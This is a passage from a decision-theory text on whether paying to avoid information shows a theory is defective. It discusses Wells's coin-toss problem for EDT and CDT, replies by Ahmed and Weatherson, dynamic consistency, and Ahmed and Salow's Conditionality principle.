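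The principle also applies to information. Without the witness, an agent facing the coin bet can take it or decline it. With her report, the agent has four plans: take the bet whatever she says, decline it whatever she says, do as she suggests, or do the opposite. If the agent can pick any of these, the report only adds to its options, and an agent who is worse off for hearing it resembles Abby.

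### Wells's coin toss

The "Why ain'cha rich?" test favors the theory whose followers end up with more money. Its result can differ from that of the criterion that a theory is defective if it places a negative value on information. In Optional Newcomb, followers of EDT pay to avoid information and still end up richer than followers of CDT. Wells wanted a problem in which followers of EDT would pay to avoid information and also end up poorer, even though everyone had the same opportunities.

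In his problem, someone tosses a fair coin and puts in a box either a cheque for $6,000, if it lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000, if it lands tails. The agent has to take the box, but may choose whether to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying gains the agent nothing. A very reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay, and has set a light according to these rules:

- If the box holds the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free, she turns the light on.
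- If the box holds the invoice and she expects the agent to pay, she turns the light off.
- Otherwise, she tosses another coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent who follows EDT can expect these results after looking.

| Light | Choice | Chance of the cheque | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
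| On | Pay $3,000 | 1 | $3,000 |
| On | Take for free | 2/3 | $2,667 |
| Off | Pay $3,000 | 1/3 | −$3,667 |
| Off | Take for free | 0 | −$4,000 |

Whatever the light shows, EDT recommends paying $3,000 for a box that the agent could have for free. The agent can foresee this before looking, and knows that paying would leave it with an average of −$2,000 instead of $1,000. Looking at the light is therefore worth −$3,000, so the agent pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. An agent that follows CDT looks at the light, ignores it and gains $1,000 on average.

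In this case, the mistake is paying $3,000 for the box, and the fee is a sensible precaution under both theories. An agent should pay the fee if it expects to follow EDT after seeing the light and keep its money if it expects to follow CDT, whichever theory it follows now. In Optional Newcomb, by contrast, only an agent who follows EDT at both stages pays.

Defenders of EDT could blame the loss on the agent's inability to bind itself. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, so this can't explain why they do better.

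Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells had not described a decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse. He finds four possible decision problems in the example and holds that in each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT. One might think so because agents face different decisions about the fee. An agent who would pay for the box after looking must choose between −$2,000 and −$1,000, while one who wouldn't must choose between $1,000 and −$1,000. EDT recommends the better option in both decisions. Ahmed adds that in another case, followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up worse off.

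His reply weakens the comparison between the two groups, but it doesn't explain why followers of EDT should need protection from a purchase they already consider a waste of $3,000.

Weatherson raises a difficulty that affects both tests. In his game with the coin and the demon, the highest payoff, 400, goes to a player who says "Up" after heads when the demon guesses tails. If we change this payoff to x, a follower of EDT who sees the coin still averages 42, while a player who always says "Up" averages (108 + x)/4. Seeing the coin is therefore worth −85 under EDT if x is 400, but 5 if x is 40.

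But EDT gives the same advice in both cases to a player who has seen the coin. The theories differ only on what to do after tails, when the player can no longer win x. So a theory can pass or fail the criterion because of a payoff that is irrelevant to the disputed choice. Weatherson concludes from this that arguments from riches don't suit theories that evaluate a choice only by what can still happen. A defender of EDT can make the same objection to the criterion, because it evaluates the choice after tails from a standpoint before the toss.

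### Dutch books and dynamic consistency

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. An agent who pays to avoid information need not suffer such a loss. For example, the agent who pays $1 in Optional Newcomb nearly always leaves with $999,999. Sometimes looking causes the sure loss. An agent who glances at the unmarked clock will buy the wrong bet and lose 60 cents, so it would do better to pay 10 cents not to look. Under the criterion, this payment counts against the agent's theory, even though it saves the agent 50 cents.

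The criterion has more in common with dynamic consistency. Suppose the act of looking neither affects anything the agent cares about nor is itself evidence about it. Then, by the earlier argument about policies, looking has a value of at least zero for an agent who will carry out whatever plan now seems best. So if looking has a negative value, the agent must expect to depart from that plan, which makes it dynamically inconsistent.

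A person can be dynamically inconsistent without avoiding information. Someone who resolves every morning to skip dessert but eats it every evening is inconsistent, and information plays no part in it. In cases of dynamic inconsistency, then, testing for information avoidance finds only faults that a test of dynamic consistency would also find, and it misses some of them.

Whether information avoidance reveals anything beyond inconsistency depends on what counts as inconsistency. Yudkowsky calls an agent inconsistent if it would make different commitments at different times without having learned anything new. By that definition, an agent that changes its mind after seeing into box B in Newcomb's problem is not inconsistent, so checking for information avoidance catches something that checking for inconsistency would miss. If changes of mind that the agent could foresee also count as inconsistency,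 it catches nothing extra.

The criterion requires more than dynamic consistency when looking is itself evidence. In Schwarz's case about the rain, people who don't look out of the window usually find $2 and people who do usually find $1. Under EDT, the agent should pay up to almost $1 to avoid looking if the predictor is nearly always right. The same is true under FDT if the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. Both theories fail the criterion, although the agent is dynamically consistent because its earlier and later selves agree about everything. The agent's reason not to look is the same as its reason to leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, so whether this is a defect depends on whether one-boxing is a mistake, which the criterion can't settle.

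### Making one's act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with advice they call Conditionality. A rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. For example, someone who has to bet on heads or tails could make the bet depend on whether it will rain tomorrow. The agent could still plan to bet on heads in either case, so it loses nothing by having the choice. The agent doesn't need to learn the answer either, since a computer could place the bet according to what the coin is made of without telling the agent.

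The proof is the earlier argument that an informed policy is at least as good as an uninformed one. The agent must only be able to rank its options consistently. The question must have exactly one true answer, because otherwise a plan might be impossible to carry out. For example, nobody can follow the plan "buy the car if it is Japanese, but not if it has four-wheel drive" when the car is a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is Japanese and has four-wheel drive.

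Deriving Good's advice from this rule requires two further claims. The first is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question. The unmarked clock is a counterexample, because a glance doesn't tell the agent which of the possible pieces of evidence it has received. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing a plan beforehand. People with Allais's preferences are a counterexample, because they would choose one gamble in advance and another after hearing the news.

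Neither case is a problem for Conditionality. A machine that read the clock exactly could take the coin bet only when the number was even, which would be worth $3. Rhoda could let a machine listen to the witness for her and set it to decline the bet whatever it heard.

One could build a new criterion on this rule, by which a theory would be defective if it recommended paying to prevent one's act from depending on the answer to a question, even when one could choose now how the act would depend on it. EDT would pass in Optional Newcomb, because the agent could set a machine to look into box B and then take only that box, for an expected $990,000. CDT would pass in Maher's problem, because the agent could set the machine to do as the witness said, for an expected $1.40. The agent with the jar of marbles could set the machine to take the bet whatever the friend said, and an agent who doubted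 its own updating could let the machine do the reasoning.

Abby would fail. Suppose she may take a bet on a fair coin that wins $3 or loses $2. With only two options, she takes the bet because her expected gain is 50 cents. A machine that listens to the witness would give her four plans, and she would pick "always decline" because it comes first alphabetically. She should therefore pay anything less than 50 cents to avoid having the machine.

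The new criterion is less likely to classify a theory as defective by mistake, since blurred perception and faulty updating don't count against the theory. But it doesn't help much in choosing between EDT, CDT and FDT, because an agent who sets the machine binds its later self, whose choices caused the trouble. An agent who has to look for itself and then decide can't bind its later self this way.

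The trouble can also return if the agent must accept the machine before setting it. Suppose the buyer who follows CDT has a one in four chance of facing the seller's scheme. If he had a machine that could detect the scheme, he would set it to buy a box whenever the seller had used the scheme, at an expected loss of 25 cents each time. Knowing this beforehand, he should pay up to about 6 cents to avoid having the machine.
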